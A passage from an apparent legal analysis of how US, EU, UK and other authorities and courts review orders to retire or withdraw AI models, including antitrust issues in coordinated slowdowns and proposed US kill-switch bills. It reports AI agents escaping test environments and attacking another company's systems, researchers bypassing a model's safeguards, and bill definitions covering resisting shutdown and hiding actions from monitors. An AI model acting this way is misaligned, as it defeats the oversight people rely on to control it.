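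Customers in the European Union have somewhat stronger rights. Under the Digital Content Directive, a company can change a digital service during a contract only for a valid reason stated in the contract. If the change causes more than minor harm, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the customer can usually cancel within 30 days without charge. If the company had no right to make the change, the customer can in principle ask it to fix the service, unless this would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. OpenAI would probably argue that this exception covers running an old model for 0.1% of its users. Customers can also ask a European Consumer Centre to mediate, but OpenAI does not have to take part.

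A disabled user might sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction but not damages. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a purely online service like ChatGPT. Even if it does, the Act generally requires a business to give disabled people access to what it sells, not to change it. A bookshop, for example, does not have to stock books in Braille. A user could ask OpenAI to make its current models work with a screen reader, but probably could not demand an older model on the grounds that she found it easier to talk to.

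#### Lawsuits against keeping the model

While some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, others were suing OpenAI over psychological harm they said ChatGPT had caused. In *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, Batt and Dinçer (2025) count seven new product-liability cases brought by users and their families that month.

In a later case reported by Futurism, a man named Gordon told ChatGPT he had "lost something" when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and was relieved when OpenAI restored the older model. He later killed himself, and his family blames GPT-4o. These allegations don't establish that OpenAI is liable, but a judge asked to reinstate the model would have to take such risks into account.

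OpenAI left GPT-4o available through the API, so users would have found it harder to show irreparable harm, although many did not know how to use an API. Continued access also meant the retirement only partly protected people from the model.

### Keeping a model as evidence

A lawsuit can sometimes stop a company from deleting a model. In US federal courts, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic evidence. In a product-liability case about GPT-4o, the weights might be relevant because experts could use them to test how the model responds to similar conversations. OpenAI may therefore already have a duty to keep some versions of the model.

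The closest precedent is *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* (2025), in which news organisations claimed that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles without permission. They asked the court to make OpenAI preserve ChatGPT's output logs, which might show the chatbot reproducing their work. OpenAI objected that users expected it to delete conversations when they asked, and that privacy laws might require this. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang nonetheless ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate logs it would otherwise have deleted.

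In June, Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The court lifted the order in October (Creative Collaboration, *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs*, 2025). In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), Duane Morris describes the dispute as an attempt to balance access to evidence against privacy.

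An order to keep weights should raise fewer privacy concerns, since OpenAI would be storing its own files rather than millions of people's conversations. The plaintiff would have to explain why logs and test results were not enough. OpenAI would not have to let anyone use the model, and could normally delete it once the case was over. Such an order could therefore preserve a model for a few years without returning it to service, but only someone with a genuine lawsuit to which the model is relevant could seek one.

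### Industries that need permission to stop

#### Railways and telephones

A US railway company that wants to abandon a line must apply to the Surface Transportation Board under 49 U.S.C. 10903. The Board decides whether "public convenience and necessity" require or permit the closure, and considers whether it would seriously harm rural and community development. Customers can object. Someone who wants to save the line can offer to buy it or subsidise the service, and if the two sides cannot agree on terms, the Board can set them. Lines that have carried no local traffic for two years have a simpler procedure.

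Federal approval to abandon a line can protect a railway from damages claims under state law. In *Chicago & North Western v. Kalo Brick & Tile* (1981), an Iowa brickmaker sued a railway that had stopped serving a branch line damaged by mudslides. The Supreme Court held that the brickmaker could not bring its claim under state law because the federal regulator had already approved the abandonment.

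Telephone companies have a similar duty under section 214 of the Communications Act. Before a company discontinues or reduces service to a community, it needs a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that the public will not suffer. The FCC considers the company's costs, how much people need the service, and whether an adequate substitute is available at a reasonable price. Under its traditional rules, the FCC approves many applications automatically after 31 or 60 days unless it decides to look more closely. In 2025 it proposed to loosen these rules.

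In *Brooks-Scanlon v. Railroad Commission of Louisiana* (1920), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not force a company to keep running a railway at a loss. A law that made a developer keep an unprofitable model online indefinitely might raise the same constitutional problem.

#### Power plants

The US government can also stop a company from closing a power plant. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to run during an emergency, such as an electricity shortage. On 23 May 2025, Secretary Chris Wright used it to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, eight days before its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it. The order lasted 90 days, but the department kept renewing it into 2026 and issued similar orders for plants in other states. By the end of September 2025, keeping Campbell open had cost about $80 million after subtracting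 revenue from electricity sales.

Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the Campbell orders in the D.C. Circuit. They argued that there was no emergency, because the company had planned the closure for years and state regulators had approved it. The department said the region might run short of electricity when demand was high. The owners of Craig 1, a coal unit in Colorado, objected to the department's order to keep it available. The unit was broken at the time, and the owners argued that making them repair and run it was an unconstitutional taking of their property.

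The law lets the owners recover reasonable costs, usually from electricity customers. No comparable system exists for AI models. Hegseth threatened to compel a service in a similar way by making Anthropic supply Claude, but he relied on a different statute.

#### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats an owner's decision to close a reactor permanently as a business choice. The owner must notify the NRC within 30 days of deciding but does not need its permission. The NRC then supervises the removal of fuel and the decommissioning. Reversing the decision later is much harder. Once the owner certifies that it has permanently removed the fuel from the reactor, its licence no longer allows it to operate the reactor. The Palisades reactor in Michigan closed in 2022, and its new owner needed a series of approvals before the NRC let it return to operating status in 2025.

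#### Which comparison fits AI?

A business that builds its products around one model can lose money when the model is retired, much as a factory can when its railway line closes. But a company that loses Claude can usually switch to a rival's model, even if it has to rewrite some software, while the factory often has no other railway nearby. Models also change much faster than railways. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. If a regulator held a full hearing on every retirement, developers would have to keep running many models that hardly anyone used.

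Under the railway procedure, a shipper can offer to subsidise a line. A rule could similarly require a developer to consider users' offers to pay extra for a model before retiring it. Users who wanted GPT-4o back made such offers. Forcing the developer to sell the weights to someone else would be riskier, because the buyer might remove the safeguards or fail to protect the model from theft.

The reactor is a better comparison when a developer stops for safety reasons. Taking a dangerous model offline normally reduces the immediate risk to the public, as closing a reactor does, so a safety regulator has more reason to check the restart than the shutdown. The power-plant comparison would be more convincing if, for example, hospitals or power companies relied on the model for defence against cyberattacks, because withdrawing it suddenly could also be dangerous.

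### When competitors agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between separate companies that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not prohibit a developer from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models until March, each would be giving up its freedom to compete, and a court could examine the agreement.

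In his September essay, Amodei suggested that companies could coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says these limits might cover the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. In an antitrust case, a court would have to decide which of two tests to apply to such an agreement. Some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare promises to restrict output, are illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Under the more lenient rule of reason, the court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

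Safety is a weaker defence to an antitrust claim than it might seem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices with clients until they had been chosen for the job. They argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Sherman Act does not let companies justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public. Developers who say competition is making AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

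David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees that such agreements are a problem. According to Clubic, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions needed for a legitimate joint project. The second argument would fit an agreement in which three developers built a shared test for cyberattacks and held back models until they had run it, because the delay would be part of a real project. A simple promise to train more slowly would be much harder to defend. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their own case by talking about a slowdown instead of joint safety protocols.

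#### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. They claimed that the companies had agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They wanted to represent all paid subscribers in the country. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* says the plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

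The plaintiffs' main evidence was that the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Public support for an idea is not necessarily an agreement to carry it out. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour.

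The plaintiffs could strengthen their case with evidence of private talks. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies had been in contact for weeks and were working on an industry standards body. If the case proceeds far enough, the plaintiffs may be able to see records of those discussions. But companies can discuss safety without agreeing to delay anything, so the strength of this evidence would depend largely on what they said.

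If the subscribers won, the court could forbid the companies to act on the agreement, and the subscribers could claim three times their losses. Those losses would be hard to calculate, because nobody had built the better model they went without. Winning might not speed up development either, because each company could still decide independently to wait.

#### Permission and exemptions

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and OpenAI executive Chris Lehane also said the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver. But Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. These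 positions are compatible if the companies think they can already share safety research but need an exemption before they agree on the pace of development.

Officials were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption for safety work. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He was suggesting that the big developers wanted to keep out smaller rivals. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work but said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, also thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption.

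Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents customers from suing. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), for example, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code.

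The agencies said in 2014 that competitors could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could use similar reasoning to justify warning each other about a new jailbreak, but Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement does not settle whether they can coordinate release dates. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures and standards bodies some protection, including a requirement that courts apply the rule of reason to covered activities. Holland & Knight thinks the Act would only partly protect an agreement on pacing.

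Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence purposes. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the goal. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The procedure might suit a temporary pause after a serious AI incident, but only if the administration wanted one.

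InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes Amodei's later proposal for a law that would let the government block training or deployment when safeguards fall behind a model's abilities. If a law set the limits, the companies would not need to agree on them privately.

#### European competition law

An agreement between American developers could also break EU law if it affected competition in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. An AI pause would have a very different purpose,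 since the carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm. But the case shows that companies can break Article 101 by agreeing to limit innovation, even if they never discuss prices.

Article 101(3) allows an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers would probably find it hardest to show that an agreement was indispensable, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already paused separately. They could answer that any company that waits long while its rivals continue will fall behind. The July statement about competitive pressure, which the American subscribers use as evidence of a conspiracy, would support that answer. Developers would have to judge at their own risk whether an agreement meets the conditions,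 because the Commission stopped approving agreements in advance in 2004 and now offers only informal guidance in unusual cases.

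## How do the European Union and other jurisdictions review such orders?

If the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered a developer to take a model off the European market, the developer could ask an EU court to annul the decision. EU law has no equivalent of ECRA's bar on ordinary review. The developer's customers would find it much harder to sue, and the court would probably not suspend the decision during the case. The Commission has had the power to order a model's withdrawal since 2 August 2026 but had not used it by early December.

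Data protection authorities in Italy, Brazil and Ireland have acted against AI services. No court appears to have ruled on whether any of the resulting halts was lawful. In Britain, the internet regulator needs a court's approval to have a service blocked.

### The Commission's powers over a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Member states and the Commission share enforcement (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026), but the Commission's AI Office deals with general-purpose models directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission would therefore make any decision under these powers to withdraw Claude or the model underlying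 ChatGPT, and the EU courts in Luxembourg would review it.

The Commission can begin by asking the developer, which the AI Act calls the provider, for documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under *Article 92* of the Act. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

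For these tests, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand the weights, the source code and everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show how officials tested the model.

Under *Article 93*, also in the European Commission's online text, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can request risk reduction only if its tests have raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Article 93 does not attach that condition to a withdrawal, even though withdrawal is more drastic. A court would probably still expect solid evidence, because EU law requires every such measure to be proportionate.

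Withdrawing a model that runs on the provider's own servers would mean cutting off European users. A recall would achieve much less if the provider had already published the weights.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lutnick's letter of 30 June also recorded commitments but did not close the matter.

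A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text. A developer with €20 billion in annual sales could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

#### The provider's right to a hearing

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's unredacted file, except for internal Commission documents.

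Those rules concern fines. A provider facing a withdrawal order must rely mainly on Article 94, which applies the protections in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks (recital reproduced in Springlex, 2024). Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

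The Commission could therefore act as quickly as Lutnick did in June. Unlike him, it would have to give its reasons and reconsider after hearing the developer.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and it has made a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act. A provider could challenge this power by arguing that the legislature never granted it. The Commission wrote the regulation under two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for tests and for fines, and neither mentions interim bans. The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only covers urgent cases.

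### What the Commission has used so far

The only power the Commission has publicly confirmed using is its power to request information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but that was the weekend Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.

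More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.

The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the agents that had escaped from their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO dates the questions to Friday 6 November, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission approached both companies in October, so there may have been two rounds.

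Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission has also said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and that it is building secure facilities to test models itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups want the Commission to use every measure available, up to removal from the market.

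It is uncertain how far the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during that research. Even if they are right, withdrawal would be a poor remedy for a model that is not yet on the market, and the Commission would need to ask the company to change how it tests the model.

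### How the EU courts would review a withdrawal

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. A company would start in the General Court, the lower of the institution's two courts, and could appeal to the higher one on points of law.

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a court annul a decision if the institution lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. The challenger normally has two months to sue, plus ten days under the court's rules.

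Suppose the AI Office tests a chatbot model from an American developer and finds that it can help criminals break into hospital computers. On 1 March 2027, the Commission requests that the developer withdraw the model from the EU.

#### The developer's case

Under *IBM v Commission* (1981), the developer could not have sued earlier, when the Commission first opened proceedings. In that case, the Commission had told IBM that it was opening a competition case and had sent the company its objections. IBM asked the Court to annul both steps. The Court refused because they were only preparatory, and IBM could complain about any errors when it challenged the final decision. A company can challenge only a measure that has binding legal effects and clearly changes its legal position, a test similar to the US rule on final agency action.

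| Commission's step | Could the developer challenge it immediately? |
|---|---|
| Invitation to a structured dialogue | No, it has no binding effect |
| Decision demanding access to the model | Probably, because refusal can lead to a fine |
| Opening of proceedings | No, under *IBM* |
| Preliminary findings | No, under *IBM* |
| Interim ban | Yes |
| Request to withdraw the model | Probably |
| Fine | Yes, and the court can also change the amount |

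The developer may not be able to challenge the withdrawal immediately, because Article 93 calls it a "request". The Commission could argue that the developer must wait until it is fined for refusing. This argument would be weak, since under *IBM* the substance of a measure matters more than its form, and few companies would risk 3% of their turnover to get a hearing. The developer would be safest to treat 1 March as the start of the time limit and sue by 11 May.

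The developer would have standing because the Commission addressed the decision to it. It could argue that the Commission gave inadequate reasons, denied it a fair hearing, or could have dealt with the danger by requiring a new safeguard instead.

In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges should leave the Commission some discretion over complex economic questions. But they must check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it supports the conclusion. Judges would probably treat technical findings about an AI model in a similar way, and they would not retest the model themselves.

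The Commission could act before anyone used the model to attack a hospital. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the drug company challenged an EU ban on adding an antibiotic to animal feed. The EU feared that this would make bacteria resistant to medicines that people need, but the science was uncertain. The court upheld the ban, holding that the EU could act before it had full proof, though not on a purely hypothetical risk. Test results showing that the model could break into typical hospital software would probably be enough to justify an order, but speculation about what a future version might do would not.

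#### Would the court suspend the withdrawal?

Under Article 278 TFEU, starting a case does not suspend the decision, but the court can suspend it. Article 279 lets the court order other interim measures. The developer would have to show that its case had some apparent merit and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge would also weigh that harm against the public interest.

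Lost sales are usually not irreparable harm, because money can make up for them later. The developer would have to show, for example, that the withdrawal threatened its survival or would permanently destroy its position in the market. That would be difficult for a large company that could still sell the model outside the EU.

Other companies have been refused suspensions and then waited months or years for a judgment. Pfizer lost its request for a suspension in 1999 and waited until 2002 for the judgment. In February 2024, the General Court's president refused to suspend a decision that placed TikTok's owner, ByteDance, under stricter competition rules. The court used a faster procedure but still took about eight months to decide the case.

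Amazon objected to an EU law that required it to publish details of the advertisements on its site, and a judge initially suspended that requirement. In March 2024, the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm without it, but gave more weight to the law's aim of protecting the public online. A judge would have even more reason to refuse to suspend an order against an AI model if the Commission had evidence that the model endangered hospitals.

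In an emergency, the court's president can suspend a decision before hearing from the other side. This might make a model available again for a few days or weeks while the judge considers the arguments.

If the developer won, the court would annul the withdrawal order, but the Commission could often reissue it after correcting its error. To get compensation, the developer would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, which is harder than proving that the order was unlawful.

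#### A customer's case

Suppose a small company in Lyon has built appointment software for clinics on the same model, and the withdrawal stops the software from working. The Commission did not address its decision to the company, so the company would normally have to show that the decision was of "direct and individual concern" to it.

Direct concern means that the decision changes the company's legal position and leaves no real choice to whoever carries it out. The company could argue that the developer had to cut it off and could no longer perform their contract. The Commission would reply that losing a supplier is an economic effect, not a legal one.

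Individual concern would be a greater obstacle. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer of clementines challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its import duty. The Court held that he could bring the challenge only if the decision affected him because of something that set him apart from everyone else, as an addressee is set apart. Importing clementines did not set him apart because anybody could do it, and the same is true of building software on a commercial model.

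The Lyon company's best precedent may be *Piraiki-Patraiki v Commission* (1985). Greek exporters challenged a decision that let France limit imports of their cotton yarn. Some had already signed contracts to deliver yarn during the months the decision covered, and the Court let them sue because the Commission had to consider the effect on such companies. The Lyon company also has a contract, but the AI Act does not clearly require the Commission to consider each customer's position before it withdraws a model.

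The Treaty makes it easier to challenge "regulatory acts" that need no further implementation, because the challenger has to show only direct concern. But a regulatory act is an act of general application, and a decision ordering one developer to withdraw one model does not appear to be that.

Legion LegalTech probably had standing in Washington, but a company in its position would probably lack it in Luxembourg. If the developer sued, the company could ask to join the case in the developer's support. It could also sue the developer in a French court for breach of contract. If the developer cited the Commission's decision as a defense, the French judge could ask the Court of Justice whether that decision was valid. This second route would probably take more than a year and would depend on the terms of the contract.

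A customer that wants tighter controls has a clearer role. A business that builds a general-purpose model into its own AI systems can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let the business comment before closing them without a fine. In *Metro v Commission* (1977), a competition case, the Court let a wholesaler that had complained about a manufacturer challenge the Commission's decision in the manufacturer's favour. The Lyon company could cite *Metro* if it had complained that the model was unsafe and the Commission had taken no action, but not if it wanted the model back.

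### When national authorities stopped AI services

The best-known halts outside the United States came from privacy regulators. They could act because AI companies use personal data to train models and to answer users.

| Halt | Legal basis | Duration | Who reviewed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | About four weeks | The regulator itself | OpenAI made changes and restored the service |
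| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | EU data protection law | No end date | No known court review | No announced end |
| Meta's AI training in Brazil, 2024 | Brazil's data protection law | 59 days | The regulator's board | The board lifted the ban with conditions |
| Training of Grok on some European posts, 2024 | Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 | Permanent for the data in question | The High Court, without deciding the merits | X agreed not to use the data |

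#### Italy

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a regulator limit or ban the use of personal data. The Garante said that OpenAI had not properly informed users, had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy because it could hardly run the service there without processing their data, although the order did not mention switching it off.

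On 11 April, the Garante listed the changes it wanted, including clearer information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had the right to go to court but negotiated instead, as Anthropic did three years later.

Only the penalty went to court. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then ChatGPT had been back in Italy for nearly three years, so the ruling did not help Italians who had lost access in 2023.

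The Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. It had asked the Chinese developer what data it collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante rejected this response. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could reportedly still reach its website. An order against a foreign company with no local office may be hard to enforce, and the company may see little reason to challenge it.

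#### Brazil

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais, then about $9,000, for each day it disobeyed. The order was a preventive measure, which the ANPD can impose before it finishes an investigation. Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, and that month it also switched off some of its generative AI tools in Brazil, although the order concerned training.

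The ANPD's board lifted the ban on 30 August after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier to object. Meta also had to leave out the data of children and teenagers for the time being. This was internal reconsideration rather than outside review, but it produced a result faster than most courts would have.

#### Ireland

In early August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court because it believed X had broken the GDPR by using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lets the regulator ask the court for an urgent order to suspend or prohibit the use of data. On 8 August, X promised to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August.

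On 4 September, X made the promise permanent and the court ended the case without deciding whether the training had been lawful. Grok stayed available to users throughout. The case is separate from the Commission's January 2026 investigation of X, which concerned sexualised images that people had made with Grok.

These privacy powers would be of limited use against a model like Mythos 5. A regulator can stop a company from misusing personal data, but a model that handles data lawfully may still be very good at finding ways to hack into a power grid.

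### Asking a court first in Britain

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator, Ofcom, can investigate and fine an online service, but it has to apply to a court for an order requiring internet providers to block the service. In England, that court is the High Court.

Ofcom can ask a court for two kinds of order. A service restriction order requires other businesses, such as payment companies or advertisers, to stop supporting the service. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to stop people in Britain from reaching the service. Before granting an access order, the judge must be satisfied that the service has broken its duties, that a service restriction order would not be enough to prevent significant harm, and that blocking access is proportionate. The court can make an interim order on weaker evidence if the risk of harm is too serious to wait.

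This procedure requires the regulator to present its evidence before users lose access, whereas a court could have examined the June order only afterwards. Its disadvantage is delay, which an interim order reduces.

The Act is a poor fit for most frontier models. Parliament wrote it mainly to deal with illegal content and harm to children on social media, search engines and pornography sites. The Act can cover a chatbot that, for example, searches the web or lets users share its answers with each other. It would be difficult to use the Act against a model simply for being good at hacking.

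If a minister or regulator took a model offline under some other power, the usual challenge would be judicial review. A claimant in England must file promptly, and no later than three months after the decision, so a company that waits ten weeks without a good reason may already be too late. Legion LegalTech sued after 11 days, which would have been soon enough.

The claimant also needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which is much easier to show than the individual concern required in Luxembourg. In 1994, the High Court let a campaign group, the World Development Movement, challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia, partly because nobody else was likely to, and the group won. The Lyon company's British competitor could therefore probably challenge a withdrawal in London, and a safety group might be able to challenge a decision to let a dangerous model return.

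## What review would a purpose-built US shutdown law provide?

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the government an express power to take a model offline, and both would let the developer challenge the order in court. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably allow ordinary APA review, which ECRA rules out. But its orders would have no end date, and only the developer would have a stated right to appeal. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 or 90 days, and the government would have to justify them at a hearing. Neither bill had passed by early December.

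### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, cites that attack and the June order as reasons for the bill. It says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

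Lieu's office has also posted a draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the introduced bill has the same coverage thresholds, reporting deadline, penalties and exclusion for testing as the draft. The two versions may still differ in detail, including on appeals.

The draft covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through an online service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The draft does not seem to cover a developer that only publishes its system's weights for download.

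The revenue test might exclude the newest models, which are often the ones that worry officials most. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had earned nothing from the model in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could argue that the test applies to the combined revenue from all of a company's large models. It could also fix the problem when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year.

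Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off particular users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

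Other covered incidents require no damage. They include interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, concealing the system's actions from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent switching off one of its safety restrictions without permission could qualify, even if an engineer restored the restriction a minute later.

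The Secretary's order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Shutting down a whole model because of that coding agent would probably be unlawful if suspending one account were enough. The Secretary would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A court could check whether the Secretary had met both requirements. The June order, by contrast, involved no interagency review.

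#### The exclusion for testing

An incident does not count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). This exclusion could put the Hugging Face attack outside the bill, because the attack began in one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved an unreleased model.

OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of the test. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they entered another company's systems. DHS's reading seems better, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI could also argue that the bill does not cover a model it had never offered to customers.

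The bill would not clearly have authorised the June order either. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in what looks like structured testing, and nobody reported that the model had pursued a goal of its own. Commerce could still have used ECRA, because the bill does not limit the government's other powers.

#### After an order

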